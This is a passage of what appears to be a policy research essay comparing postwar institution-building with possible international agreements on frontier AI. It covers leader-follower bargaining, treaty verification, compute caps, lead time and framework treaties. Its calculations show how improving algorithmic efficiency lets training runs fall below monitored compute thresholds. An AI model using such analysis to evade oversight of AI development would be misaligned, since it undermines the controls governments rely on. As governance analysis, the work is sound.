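The premise about fear holds best. Patell and Guest worry that a rival might start a war to stop the United States from getting AI that could threaten the rival's survival, though the researchers they cite disagree widely about how likely this is. Private ownership of the models does little to reassure rivals. When Google's DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of American state power. Countries that buy American AI have more reason to fear abandonment, especially since Washington cut off access to two models in June. The same governments felt both fears in 1945, but with AI the fears belong mostly to different countries, so a promise to keep supplying customers would not reassure China.

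Nobody knows whether the American lead will fade. Better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, so a small lead could compound. But followers also learn from leaders. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind. The follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from discoveries that spread from the leader, and at the same level of capability its own research runs at only about 13 per cent of the leader's pace. Gan fitted these numbers to a scenario rather than measuring them, but they show that the lead stays short if the follower can keep learning from the leader, and that the follower drops far behind if the leader can stop this.

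The American and Chinese governments already disagree over distillation, a method of extracting capabilities from a model. In September three American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distill American models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation.

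The democracy premise fails for the United States and China, the pair that matters most, because China is not a democracy. Ikenberry counted on American democracy's slow, open procedures to make promises hard to drop, but Patell and Guest stress that a state's intentions can change when new people take office, or when the same people see dominance within reach. Trump and Xi's understanding about human control of military AI involved neither Congress nor a written text, so it is easier to drop than the promises Ikenberry had in mind.

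### A lead that fades and a lead that grows

An example with invented numbers shows why the forecast matters. A leader and its followers divide gains worth 1 in each of two periods, now and later, and both sides value later gains at 0.9 of present ones. Without rules, the leader takes 0.8 now. Its later share falls to 0.5 in the 1945 version, as the others recover, and rises to 0.95 in the AI version, as its lead compounds. Rules fix one share for both periods and add 0.05 per period to each side by preventing some conflict and waste.

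Each side compares the fixed share with its average share over the two periods. In the 1945 version, the leader's average is (0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5) ÷ 1.9, or about 0.66. In the AI version, it is (0.8 + 0.9 × 0.95) ÷ 1.9, or about 0.87. If the rules fix the leader's share near its average, neither side loses from the division and both gain the extra 0.05.

| | Leader without rules | Leader with rules | Followers without rules | Followers with rules |
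|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945, now | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 1945, later | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Growing lead, now | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Growing lead, later | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

In both versions, both sides gain from the bargain over the two periods combined. But in the 1945 version the followers would do better by leaving later, since they would get 0.50 outside the rules and only 0.39 inside. The leader makes its sacrifice first, so it wants institutions that will keep the others from leaving once they have recovered.

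If its lead is growing, the leader gains by leaving the institution later, when it would get 0.95 outside and 0.92 inside. The followers make their sacrifice first, accepting 0.18 when they could have had 0.20, in return for protection that the leader will then have a reason to withdraw. If they foresee this, they will refuse to sign, even though everyone would have been better off if the bargain were kept. The postwar institutions had to retain allies as they recovered, whereas an AI institution would have to retain its strongest member as the others lost the means to retaliate.

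The followers could keep the leader from leaving by giving it a larger share. With a share of 0.90, the leader would get 0.95 each period, including the gain from the rules, and would have no reason to leave. The followers would get 0.15 each period, still more in total than without rules. But this works only because the rules add 0.05 a period to each side. If they added 0.02, no share that the followers would accept could keep the leader in. Rules for dangerous AI are useful mostly because they prevent harm, so a leader is more likely to stay if it believes the danger is real.

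If the American lead is going to shrink, the reasoning of 1945 applies again. Washington should want rules soon, while others still need its chips, and Beijing should hold out for better terms. Some people argue on this basis that Washington is missing a "Bretton Woods moment". American influence after 1945 rested partly on institutions that other countries had joined willingly, and these critics think the present government is neglecting this source of influence. Their advice suits a leader in decline, but a government that expects its lead to compound would be limiting itself just as its advantage grew. Even a declining leader needs partners who cannot wait, as Britain could not in 1945. The argument also assumes that an order led by Washington would be good for everyone else.

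The two sides may also disagree about how the leader's position will change. In the example, a leader that expects to reach 0.95 will refuse any fixed share below 0.82, while followers who expect the leader to fall to 0.5 will concede at most 0.71. No fixed share satisfies both, although both would still gain from rules. The present situation may be close to this, since Trump is confident of the American lead and China has some reason to expect to close it.

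The example leaves out how the burden of a particular rule can change. In the 1945 version the followers leave first, but in reality the United States abandoned the gold link, which had become a burden as its lead shrank.

### Promises that an aggressive leader would also make

Patell and Guest classify the ways a leader could try to prove its good intentions. One is to give something up at the start, for instance by funding a generous aid programme. But a leader that planned to dominate its rivals would do the same, because it has even more to gain from keeping them calm until it is strong enough.

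A public promise is somewhat better, because breaking one damages a state's reputation. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects reputation to be the main reason for great powers to comply if they cannot switch off one another's AI development. He adds that reputation matters most while states with advanced AI still gain from trading with the others, but that it is uncertain whether they will.

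The leader could also put assets in escrow that it would forfeit if it broke its word. In the two-period example, a deposit worth more than 0.03 of the later period's gains would be enough to keep it in the agreement. But a sum that is enormous today may look small to a country once AI has multiplied its economy.

The most thorough way for a leader to bind itself is to make the bad outcome impossible, for example with AI systems that refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty. Developers cannot yet make such refusals reliable, and a rival would also have to know the leader had no secret second system. Patell and Guest think no single measure would reassure a rival who was certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power. Several measures together might, but only alongside technical breakthroughs.

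### What Washington, Beijing and the companies say

Trump rejected global rules outright at the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He added that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management, and that he was proud of American leadership in it. The speech is weak evidence of whether he expects that lead to last, because a leader who simply disliked international organisations would talk the same way.

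Washington does make agreements with countries it chooses, such as the supply-chain declaration it had signed four days earlier, but protecting supply chains does not limit what the United States may build. The nine partners, listed in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, so they are not Ikenberry's circle of democracies either.

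Xi had already called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai four months before his appeal in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also called for cooperation, but the account mentions no specific mechanism. Supporting common rules is easy for the country that is behind, since any limit on the most advanced systems would affect the leader first.

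On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier AI. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* lists his proposals as independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among developers, and more international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Amodei also wanted the United States to keep its lead and continue restricting sales of advanced chips to China. China has shown less interest in slowing down.

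Two days later a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for containing China. Neither reply makes clear whether China would slow down if the United States did.

AI companies have their own reason to want limits that cover everyone, since a firm that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. But under Amodei's version, the rules would apply to all while the United States stayed ahead, which resembles lock-in. Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety looks like when Washington also restricts China's access to computing power. In 1945 the United States paid for Britain's consent with a loan, whereas this offer would withhold the computing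 power that China most wants.

### Uncertainty about who will lead

If neither government knows which will be ahead, each has a reason to want rules that protect whichever falls behind. Political parties agree on fair election rules more easily before the vote than after it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967, two and a half years before anyone walked on the Moon. The treaty barred every country from claiming territory there, and the United States kept to it after its astronauts got there first.

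Patell and Guest add that a rival's doubts make reassurance easier. China may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is on the way to one, or that Americans would use it to destroy other states. It may also expect any such advantage to be temporary. In that case, Washington needs only to keep China's fear below the level at which it would risk war, and only until the balance of power changes.

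Uncertainty may help both sides reach an agreement, but once it ends, one side can gain by leaving. Suppose that in the two-period example both sides give even odds to the leader's later share being 0.5 or 0.95. The leader's average share comes to 0.76, and both sides would sign near that figure. If the lead then grows, the leader gains 0.14 by leaving, and if it shrinks, the followers gain 0.21. Both gains are larger than in the versions where everyone knew the future. The Outer Space Treaty has avoided this test because territory on the Moon has had little practical value so far.

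Uncertainty about who will lead in AI can also push governments to race, since racing is one way to find out. That uncertainty is a good reason to negotiate early, but something else has to keep the winner in the agreement.

### Verification in place of trust

Agreements between states that distrust each other usually depend on checks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, contains a full draft treaty based on such checks. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000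 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China would gain only about six months. They acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead and that the political will for it does not exist.

In Gan's model, two countries pause their work on more capable AI and pay for monitoring. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a secret advance that the other side fails to answer 3.2. A country that cheats gets only 1.0 if its rival finds out in time to respond. A 32 per cent chance of this is enough to deter cheating, because the expected value of cheating is then 0.68 × 3.2 plus 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, roughly the same as cooperating.

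The checks have to improve as the pause goes on, because computing power keeps growing, doubling every six months in the model, and a secret programme that starts later catches up sooner. A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's level, but one that cheats after two years needs less than six. The other side then has less time to react, so both must pay for closer monitoring, and after about 19 months the cost exceeds the gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, but the time to react shrinks regardless of those values.

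Gan leaves out a risk that may matter more than money. Coe and Vaynman, two political scientists he cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can also expose a country's weaknesses.

Verification has a more basic limit when the leader's advantage is growing, because inspectors can detect cheating but cannot stop the leader from withdrawing openly. Finke examined arms and environmental treaties and found that most specify how a state may withdraw. He recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. That notice might protect signatories against a newcomer, but it would do little for followers if the leader had just resumed development at full speed.

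Verification could do more if it came with some power to stop a state that leaves the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends comparing agreements by how much the first state to break out would improve its chance of winning the race. Limits built into the chips might keep that improvement small. Some proposals go further and give the signatories keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. A leader that accepted this would have bound itself, but it would also have given a rival the power to shut down part of its economy. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that hardware with built-in limits could take several years to develop.

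### A project that several countries own

Governments could also build the most advanced systems together and share the results. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "CERN for Frontier AI", named after the European physics laboratory. It would train frontier models with public money and could license organisations in each country to offer access. The idea resembles the atomic authority in the Baruch Plan. The paper also notes that separate projects might innovate faster than a joint one.

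Intelsat, the international satellite organisation that governments created in 1964, is one proposed model. It had a satellite serving the Atlantic by June 1965 and covered the whole world by 1969, according to *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars* (2026). Members invested in the system and had votes roughly in proportion to their investment. The American member, COMSAT, a company Congress had set up for the purpose, began with a share of about 61 per cent. The permanent agreement of the early 1970s tied each member's share to its use of the system and capped any member's vote at 40 per cent. *Open Access to Monopoly Cable Platforms Versus Direct Access* counts 85 founding members under that agreement and 144 by 2000, shortly before Intelsat became a private company.

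The United States, the technological leader, gave up its majority in Intelsat, which is close to what Ikenberry's theory describes. But it needed partners, because foreign governments controlled the other end of international telephone calls. A country that trains an AI model needs no foreign partner to use it. This is the main reason to doubt that Intelsat can serve as a precedent for AI. The leader in AI would lose independence by joining a shared project and gain mostly money and goodwill, and it may already have enough of both.

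A leader in AI could leave a jointly owned project with most of its value. Intelsat's members could not take a satellite with them when they left, but a member of an AI project could copy the model weights and keep the trained staff, and the country that hosted the data centre could seize it. Intelsat is also weak evidence that rivals would share ownership, because the Soviet Union stayed out and founded its own system with its allies in 1971. Joint ownership seems more promising among countries that could not afford to build frontier AI separately.

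### Limits between two near-equals

Two states of similar strength can both accept limits out of self-interest. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territory against missiles, because each saw that its own defences would push the other to build more missiles. Neither needed to have suddenly gained power or to be planning for its own decline. The United States and China are close enough in the capability of their AI models, though not in computing power, for a similar agreement to make sense.

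In Gan's model, by contrast, a pause between near-equals is harder to keep, because each has less time to answer a secret advance. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two were level, any secret progress would immediately put the cheater ahead, so an agreement could work only if a small lead were useless. At Gan's baseline cost of monitoring, an agreement between level rivals could never start if six months' progress were enough to win, and would last about a year if winning took twelve months' progress.

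The result depends on the assumption that a country gains more by racing alone than by joint restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) disputes this for superintelligence. If the technology is likely to destroy whoever builds it, each government prefers that nobody builds it, and races only because it does not trust the other to hold back. Verification then only has to reassure each government that the other is holding back. Gan assumes a one in five risk of catastrophe when a single country races and a one in ten risk when both pause. With his other numbers unchanged, a government would no longer prefer a secret advance if it put the risk of racing alone above about one in three.

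Officials may not rate the danger that high. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they may tolerate a 10% or greater risk of losing control if falling behind seems worse. They would also have to keep believing in the danger after one side had moved ahead.

The missile agreement lasted while the two sides were roughly equal. In December 2001, ten years after the Soviet Union broke up, President Bush gave Russia the six months' notice the treaty required for withdrawal. The United States left in June 2002, and Russia was too weak to make it stay.

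## Years of lead time, and drafting rules for a technology that keeps changing

Lead time is the time between the start of serious drafting and when governments need a text. The missile treaty collapsed about thirty years after it was signed, once one of the two parties had become much weaker, but an AI treaty could go out of date while officials are still writing it.

The planners of the 1940s had five and a half years of lead time before delegates signed the Charter in June 1945, if the count starts at the end of 1939, when Pasvolsky was urging the State Department to set up a planning committee. They had 35 months if it starts with the first meeting of Welles's subcommittee in July 1942. *Building a Workable Peace* (1946), a pamphlet from a series for American soldiers, treats the Moscow declaration of October 1943 as the first official step, which leaves only 20 months for the Allies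 to work on the plan together.

### What the planners did with the time

The planners of the 1940s used their years of lead time to revise their drafts, persuade their allies and prepare the public. These tasks require different people, and a government can have time for one but not the others.

The redrafting took up most of 1942 and 1943. Welles's group had a draft constitution by December 1942 and a version for Roosevelt by March 1943, which officials then rewrote repeatedly, van der Merwe and Hadshar report. Pasvolsky's papers in *Foreign Relations of the United States, Conferences at Washington and Quebec, 1943* include a very different draft, dated 14 August. It proposed a provisional organisation that would start during the war, prepare surrender terms, oversee occupied countries and write the plan for a permanent body. A commission under it would inspect arms. By the end of December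 1943, the planners had dropped both the provisional stage and the inspections. Members of the permanent organisation would instead promise to enter an "eventual general agreement" on armaments, according to the US State Department text.

Redrafting let the Americans discard bad ideas in Washington, where mistakes did little harm. It also gave them an advantage over the other governments. According to an American account quoted by van der Merwe and Hadshar, the others sent Roosevelt little more than general thoughts, and the American draft became the basis for discussion because it was the most complete. Hull wrote in his memoirs that the text agreed at Dumbarton Oaks contained all the essential points of the draft he had given the British and the Russians beforehand.

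Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the veto at the eight-day Yalta conference, after two years of redrafting had failed to do so. Time helped officials with questions they could answer by thinking harder, but much less with questions about power.

Persuading allies took longer than the conferences suggest. In August 1943 Pasvolsky noticed that large and small countries were uneasy because Washington had acted alone and from a dominant position on relief, food and money. He also feared that the Allies would drift apart as the war ended. He wanted Moscow involved at every stage, partly because its response would show early how far it intended to cooperate.

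The monetary plans were the most thoroughly prepared. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published 41 documents on the exploratory talks of 1943 alone. Britain and the United States exchanged plans in 1942 and published them in April 1943. Keynes's plan would have let countries run up overdrafts of about $26 billion, while the American plan provided for a fund of at least $5 billion. In Washington that autumn, the two sides agreed on roughly $8 billion for the Allied countries. They published a joint statement of principles in April 1944, and a smaller group of countries met in Atlantic City in June to prepare for the main conference. At Bretton Woods, delegates from 44 nations planned subscriptions of $8.8 billion. They could finish in three weeks because the two main powers had spent two years narrowing their differences.

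China had less time than the Soviet Union to influence the United Nations. By the Office of the Historian's dates, the Americans and British spent 39 days with the Soviet delegation at Dumbarton Oaks and then nine with the Chinese. The Latin American governments saw the text only after it was published. On 29 December 1944, Edward Stettinius, Hull's successor, was going through its first chapter with their ambassadors, according to the Office of the Historian's *List of papers*.

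The Dumbarton Oaks proposals were published on 9 October 1944, six and a half months before the San Francisco conference, and the State Department used that time for its first big publicity campaign. It sent an eight-page pamphlet with the text to more than 1.25 million people and distributed a film about the plan. The Woodrow Wilson Foundation nearly went bankrupt posting 318,000 free copies, and another private group issued a million copies of a cartoon brochure called *From the Garden of Eden to Dumbarton Oaks*. Local papers also helped, and The Oregon Statesman (1944) printed the complete text on 22 October.

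The share of Americans who had heard of the Dumbarton Oaks proposals rose from 43 per cent in December 1944 to 52 per cent in February and 60 per cent in March, after five months of publicity. Van der Merwe and Hadshar also give a figure of 94 per cent for April, but that is the share who knew about the San Francisco conference. Support for the conference rose from 60 per cent after Roosevelt's January address to 80 per cent after Yalta. Nobody can say how much of this the pamphlets achieved, because the war news was putting the subject on front pages anyway.

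The League of Nations was drafted with little lead time. In February 1919 a commission in Paris agreed on a draft Covenant in eleven days, working from earlier British and American drafts. President Wilson published it when the peace conference was already under way. That was enough time to produce a text, and the League came into being. But Wilson's critics in the Senate first saw the text when changing it meant reopening a negotiation with the Allies.

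### The bomb and the Charter

The atomic bomb is the hardest test of lead time from the 1940s, because it changed what the Charter had to deal with. The delegates signed the Charter on 26 June 1945, twenty days before the first nuclear test, and it does not mention atomic weapons. John Foster Dulles, who had advised the American delegation, said in 1953 that it was a "pre-atomic age" charter, obsolete before it came into force, because its drafters at San Francisco had not known about the bomb.

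Some people in Washington had known about the bomb for years. On 30 September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who supervised the government's wartime science, wrote to the secretary of war recommending international control of atomic energy. They expected the American lead to be short. That same week, diplomats were finishing the Dumbarton Oaks proposals across town, but the bomb was secret and hardly any of them had heard of it, so more years of drafting would not have helped them plan for it. President Truman received his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April 1945, the day the San Francisco conference opened.

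The United Nations still reacted quickly. In January 1946, seven months after the Charter was signed, the General Assembly's first resolution created a commission on atomic energy. The Charter's drafters had given the Assembly a general power to set up new bodies, which proved more useful than any article on particular weapons would have been. But the commission could not agree on the Baruch Plan, and an international atomic agency did not open until 1957.

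Anyone can read about AI and use it, whereas the atomic bomb was secret. But companies test their strongest models internally before releasing them, and Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* (2026) that without reporting rules, a company could train and release a dangerous model before officials knew it existed. People who draft AI rules therefore need regular access to what the companies know, which may help them more than another year of drafting.

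### How long a draft begun in December 2026 has

Forecasts differ so widely that they barely narrow the estimate of how much lead time remains. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research run from 2028 to 2033. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in the spring of 2026, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. These forecasts are partly about different things. The institute asked about systems that outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and AI could take over much of AI research long before that. Drafters should pay more attention to the automation of AI research, because it could make the technology change much faster than the rules.

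If AI automates its own research in 2028, the drafters have between one and two years. The December 1943 plan came 17 months after Welles's first meeting. At that pace, a group starting in December 2026 would have a rough text, with open questions in brackets, in May 2028. It would not have time to persuade other governments or explain the text to the public. It would do better to write something short, such as a definition of an incident and a duty to report one.

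A group working at the pace of 1942 to 1945 would have a signed agreement in November 2029, and one that took the full five and a half years would have it in mid-2032. If the right date is 2033, either pace is fast enough, but the text has to remain usable through several years of change in AI before anyone relies on it. If the right date is 2050, it is 23 years away. Numbers written now would be useless by then, and officials might lose interest, as the State Department did in its 1940 plans.

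The deadline for planning may also be the point when governments lose the ability to restrain AI, rather than the arrival of advanced AI. Barnett argues that they could lose it well before they decide to use it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a few chips can run the finished model. The weights of the largest open models, at about one terabyte, fit on an ordinary disk, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch far smaller sites than those used for training. Chips are also spreading through both lawful sales and smuggling.

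Barnett lists fifteen such developments and rates eleven as difficult or almost impossible to reverse. The ratings are his own judgement, and his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants an international halt to frontier development. His best point, which does not depend on the ratings, is that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so drafters might run out of time without noticing.

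### A cap that loosens every year

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor training above 10²². In 2025 the ban would have covered near-frontier models such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so equally capable models could later fall below the limit.

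If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then after 5.5 years it will have fallen by a factor of 3^5.5, or about 420, and a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 2.4 × 10²¹. If it falls sixfold a year, the factor is about 19,000, and the same model would need about 5 × 10¹⁹. Either run would fall below the monitored tier, so a developer could carry it out lawfully without telling anyone.

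*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful estimate of this rate. It combines 1,324 test scores of 179 models into one scale of capability. It then estimates the effect of extra computation from three families of Meta's Llama models, in which larger and smaller versions shared a training method. On this scale, multiplying computation by 2.7 adds 0.168 units, while better methods alone add 0.297 units a year. A year of better methods therefore adds about as much capability as a sixfold increase in computation.

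The result is uncertain because it depends on those three families. The oldest implies a fivefold fall each year, the middle one fourfold and the newest twentyfold. The full range runs from no fall to fiftyfold, and a second method gives a central estimate of ninefold. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The highest rates cannot last for several years, because at fiftyfold a year, a single chip could within 5.5 years take under a second to train a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today.

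*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect slower change. It puts the gain over a decade at about 3,360-fold, or 2.25-fold a year, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. It also finds that the gains depend on scale, and that at very small scales they might be only twentyfold in a decade. If so, progress would slow as the computation needed became smaller, and the calculations above would overstate how far it would fall. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data to check for this.

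| Yearly fall in computation needed | Needed after 5.5 years | Escapes monitoring after | Time on 16 chips after 5.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25-fold | 1.1 × 10²² | 5.7 years | 8 days |
| Threefold | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 4.2 years | 42 hours |
| Sixfold | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 2.6 years | 55 minutes |
| Ninefold | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.1 years | 6 minutes |

The last column assumes 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the draft treaty's limit for unmonitored sites, running at half their top speed. At that speed they would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations today. This column is the roughest because a small cluster may not have the memory for a large model. Falling chip prices add to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Together with a threefold yearly gain from better methods, this would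 cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of about 1,800 in 5.5 years.

A cap fixed at 10²⁴ operations would allow steadily stronger models as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, a training run of that size in mid-2032 would match one of about 4 × 10²⁶ today, which is close to the largest known runs of 2025. Negotiators would have to lower the cap every year to keep the rule equally strict. A fixed annual cut could be too strict for years and then suddenly too loose, because progress is uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains to one change, the switch to the Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

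### Treaties that leave the details for later

Governments have written treaties for changing problems before, usually by settling what they could agree on and leaving what they could not yet know for later. A framework treaty sets out aims, meetings and procedures, and later agreements called protocols add duties.

The ozone agreements are the best-known success. Negotiations began in Stockholm in January 1982. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 required little more than research and the exchange of information, but it allowed governments to add protocols later. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of CFCs, the main chemicals responsible, by the end of the 1990s. The process took five years and eight months, slightly longer than the 1940s planning took by a generous count.

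Members can also tighten the Montreal Protocol faster than they could an ordinary treaty. If consensus fails, a large majority can approve deeper cuts in the listed chemicals, which bind every member without new ratifications. Members used the procedure in 1990 to move from halving CFCs to eliminating them by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that each state must ratify.

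This separation would suit an AI treaty. Governments could ratify the aim and the procedure once and let a technical body change the limit on training operations. But that body would have to keep tightening the limit to maintain the same protection, because an operation of training computation yields more capability every year. The ozone negotiators had to tighten their limits only when they wanted better protection, because a kilogram of a given CFC did the same damage in 1999 as in 1987.

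Governments may also never agree on the details a framework leaves for later. Chesterman contrasts ozone with climate change, where action remains difficult despite fairly clear scientific agreement. Governments signed a framework convention on climate in 1992 and added the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which the United States never ratified. The United Nations Charter also left the regulation of armaments and the supply of troops to later agreements that were never made. Postponing a question works better when members disagree because they lack information than when they disagree about who would gain.

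### Limits that an expert body may revise

Whaling is a less encouraging example from the 1940s. Britain proposed an international whaling conference in 1943, and the convention of December 1946 let members change catch limits by a three-quarters vote, without a new treaty. Yet for most of the 1950s they kept the Antarctic limit at around 15,000 "blue whale units", which counted smaller species as fractions of a blue whale, although scientists warned that stocks were shrinking. A member could also exempt itself from a change by objecting to it. Norway objected to the ban on commercial whaling that members voted for in 1982, and resumed hunting in 1993.

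An AI body would face the same pressure, because each reduction in the cap would make some company's lawful work illegal. Scher and colleagues would keep the number of parties needed for a change small, starting with a council of the United States and China. Two members can act quickly, but either could block a cut. Drafters could instead have the cap fall by a stated amount every year unless both members voted to stop it, so that one member's refusal would leave the rule strict instead of letting it weaken. However, a government might not sign a treaty that can tighten without its consent.

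Some governments already accept revisable thresholds at home. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and it lets the European Commission change that threshold. Because EU member states already share a court and a legislature, they can accept this arrangement more easily than the United States or China would.

### Texts made of separate parts

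Civil aviation suggests how to draft rules for a technology when nobody can foresee how it will change. In December 1944, governments meeting in Chicago signed a convention that created a permanent aviation organisation and put the technical standards in annexes. Two-thirds of the organisation's council can adopt or change an annex, and the decision takes effect unless a majority of member states disapproves. A state that cannot follow a standard can report how its practice differs. When commercial jets arrived in 1952, members could update the standards without renegotiating the convention.

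Aviation was an easier subject, because every state wanted planes to land safely and an airline whose government ignored the standards risked losing its routes. AI companies have no such reason to welcome a limit on training, but their governments could still divide an AI treaty in the same way. The main text could cover membership, voting, funding and the treatment of secrets, which change slowly. A separate annex could define which chips count and how many operations a training run can use before it needs approval. Inspection rules could form a third part that states may join later, once engineers know how to check a data centre without copying its contents.

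Pasvolsky had a similar idea for the United Nations as a whole. In his memorandum of 9 August 1943, he proposed a body that would begin with definite tasks and enough authority to perform them, and would gain more powers as it proved able to use them. He thought this would also make it easier to win public support. He expected the body to grow into a permanent organisation through "continuous adaptation". The Charter includes little of this and is much harder to amend than he had suggested.

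### Slowing AI to gain time

If drafting cannot speed up, governments could try to slow AI development. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, and better methods alone would supply about 0.3 units a year. If a rule held the computation used in training runs at its present level, and methods kept improving at the same rate, progress that now takes three years would take about five and a half. That is as long as the whole lead time of the 1940s, on the generous count.

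The estimate depends heavily on how much better methods contribute. That could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year, so the same progress might take anywhere from a little over three years to sixteen. Companies also find better methods by running experiments, which need computation too. And a model can become more capable by running for longer, without a larger training run. Finke argues that a cap on training computation does not pause AI development, because data and methods keep improving. Barnett concludes that holding AI back for more than a few months would also need restrictions on research. These restrictions are harder to verify than limits on chips, although only a fairly small number of researchers can currently advance the frontier. The restrictions would become less effective once AI systems did much of the research.

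Slowing down also needs an agreement. Finke recommends a cap for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for easing it. Governments could then sign a short text first and write the difficult one afterwards. But developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend the period preparing for its end, and Gan's model suggests that a pause becomes more expensive to police the longer it lasts. Finke also expects the organisation to raise the cap gradually as AI becomes safer, which may conflict with the threshold arithmetic, because better methods lower the cap needed for the same effect.

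Some measures would postpone the moment when controls become impractical without slowing AI development much. Barnett proposes that governments count existing chips, build location-reporting devices into new ones, steer small customers towards renting computing power instead of buying it, and keep the number of chip factories small. These steps would be worth taking even if the forecasts for 2050 proved right, since their burden is small compared with that of a limit on training. However, the location devices have to withstand tampering by governments, and engineers have so far produced only prototypes of monitoring systems.

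### Early rules and late rules

Chesterman takes this difficulty from David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology in the 1970s. A technology is easy to control early on, but nobody yet knows what to forbid. The risks become clearer with time, but by then people depend on the technology and it is harder to change. Chesterman's examples are American stem-cell research, which fell behind after a restriction in 2001, and social media, which governments did nothing about for two decades.

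Drafting early and waiting may both be riskier for AI than for most technologies. A rule written in 2026 around training computation may rely on the wrong measure by 2030, if developers learn to spread a training run across many small sites or to get dangerous results from small models. If drafters wait for a better measure, chips may be everywhere by then and a dangerous model may already have been copied. Companies will also have more money to fight any rule, and more customers who would miss the products it restricted.

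Barnett's answer is to act early and accept some error. That is sensible for steps a government can undo, such as a register of chips, but less convincing for the text of a treaty, because the first complete draft can shape the negotiations. The American plan framed the talks at Dumbarton Oaks because nobody else had one as detailed. A detailed AI draft built around a number of operations, such as 10²⁴, could also frame negotiations, even after that number had stopped being meaningful. Drafters can reduce this risk by recording what each number was meant to prevent and what evidence it rested on, so that a later body could replace it without having to guess the reason for it.

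## A clear end point, and whether a crisis or an agreed trigger can replace it

Officials who don't know when governments will need a text find it hard to decide when to stop revising it and start negotiating. The planners of the 1940s had an end point, a recognisable event after which governments expected new arrangements to take effect. The end of the war had four features that made it useful to them:

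1. Everyone expected it, although nobody knew the date.
2. Everyone could see that it had happened.
3. It destroyed the old arrangements.
4. It left the allies with less to offer one another, and less to withhold.

### Victory as an end point

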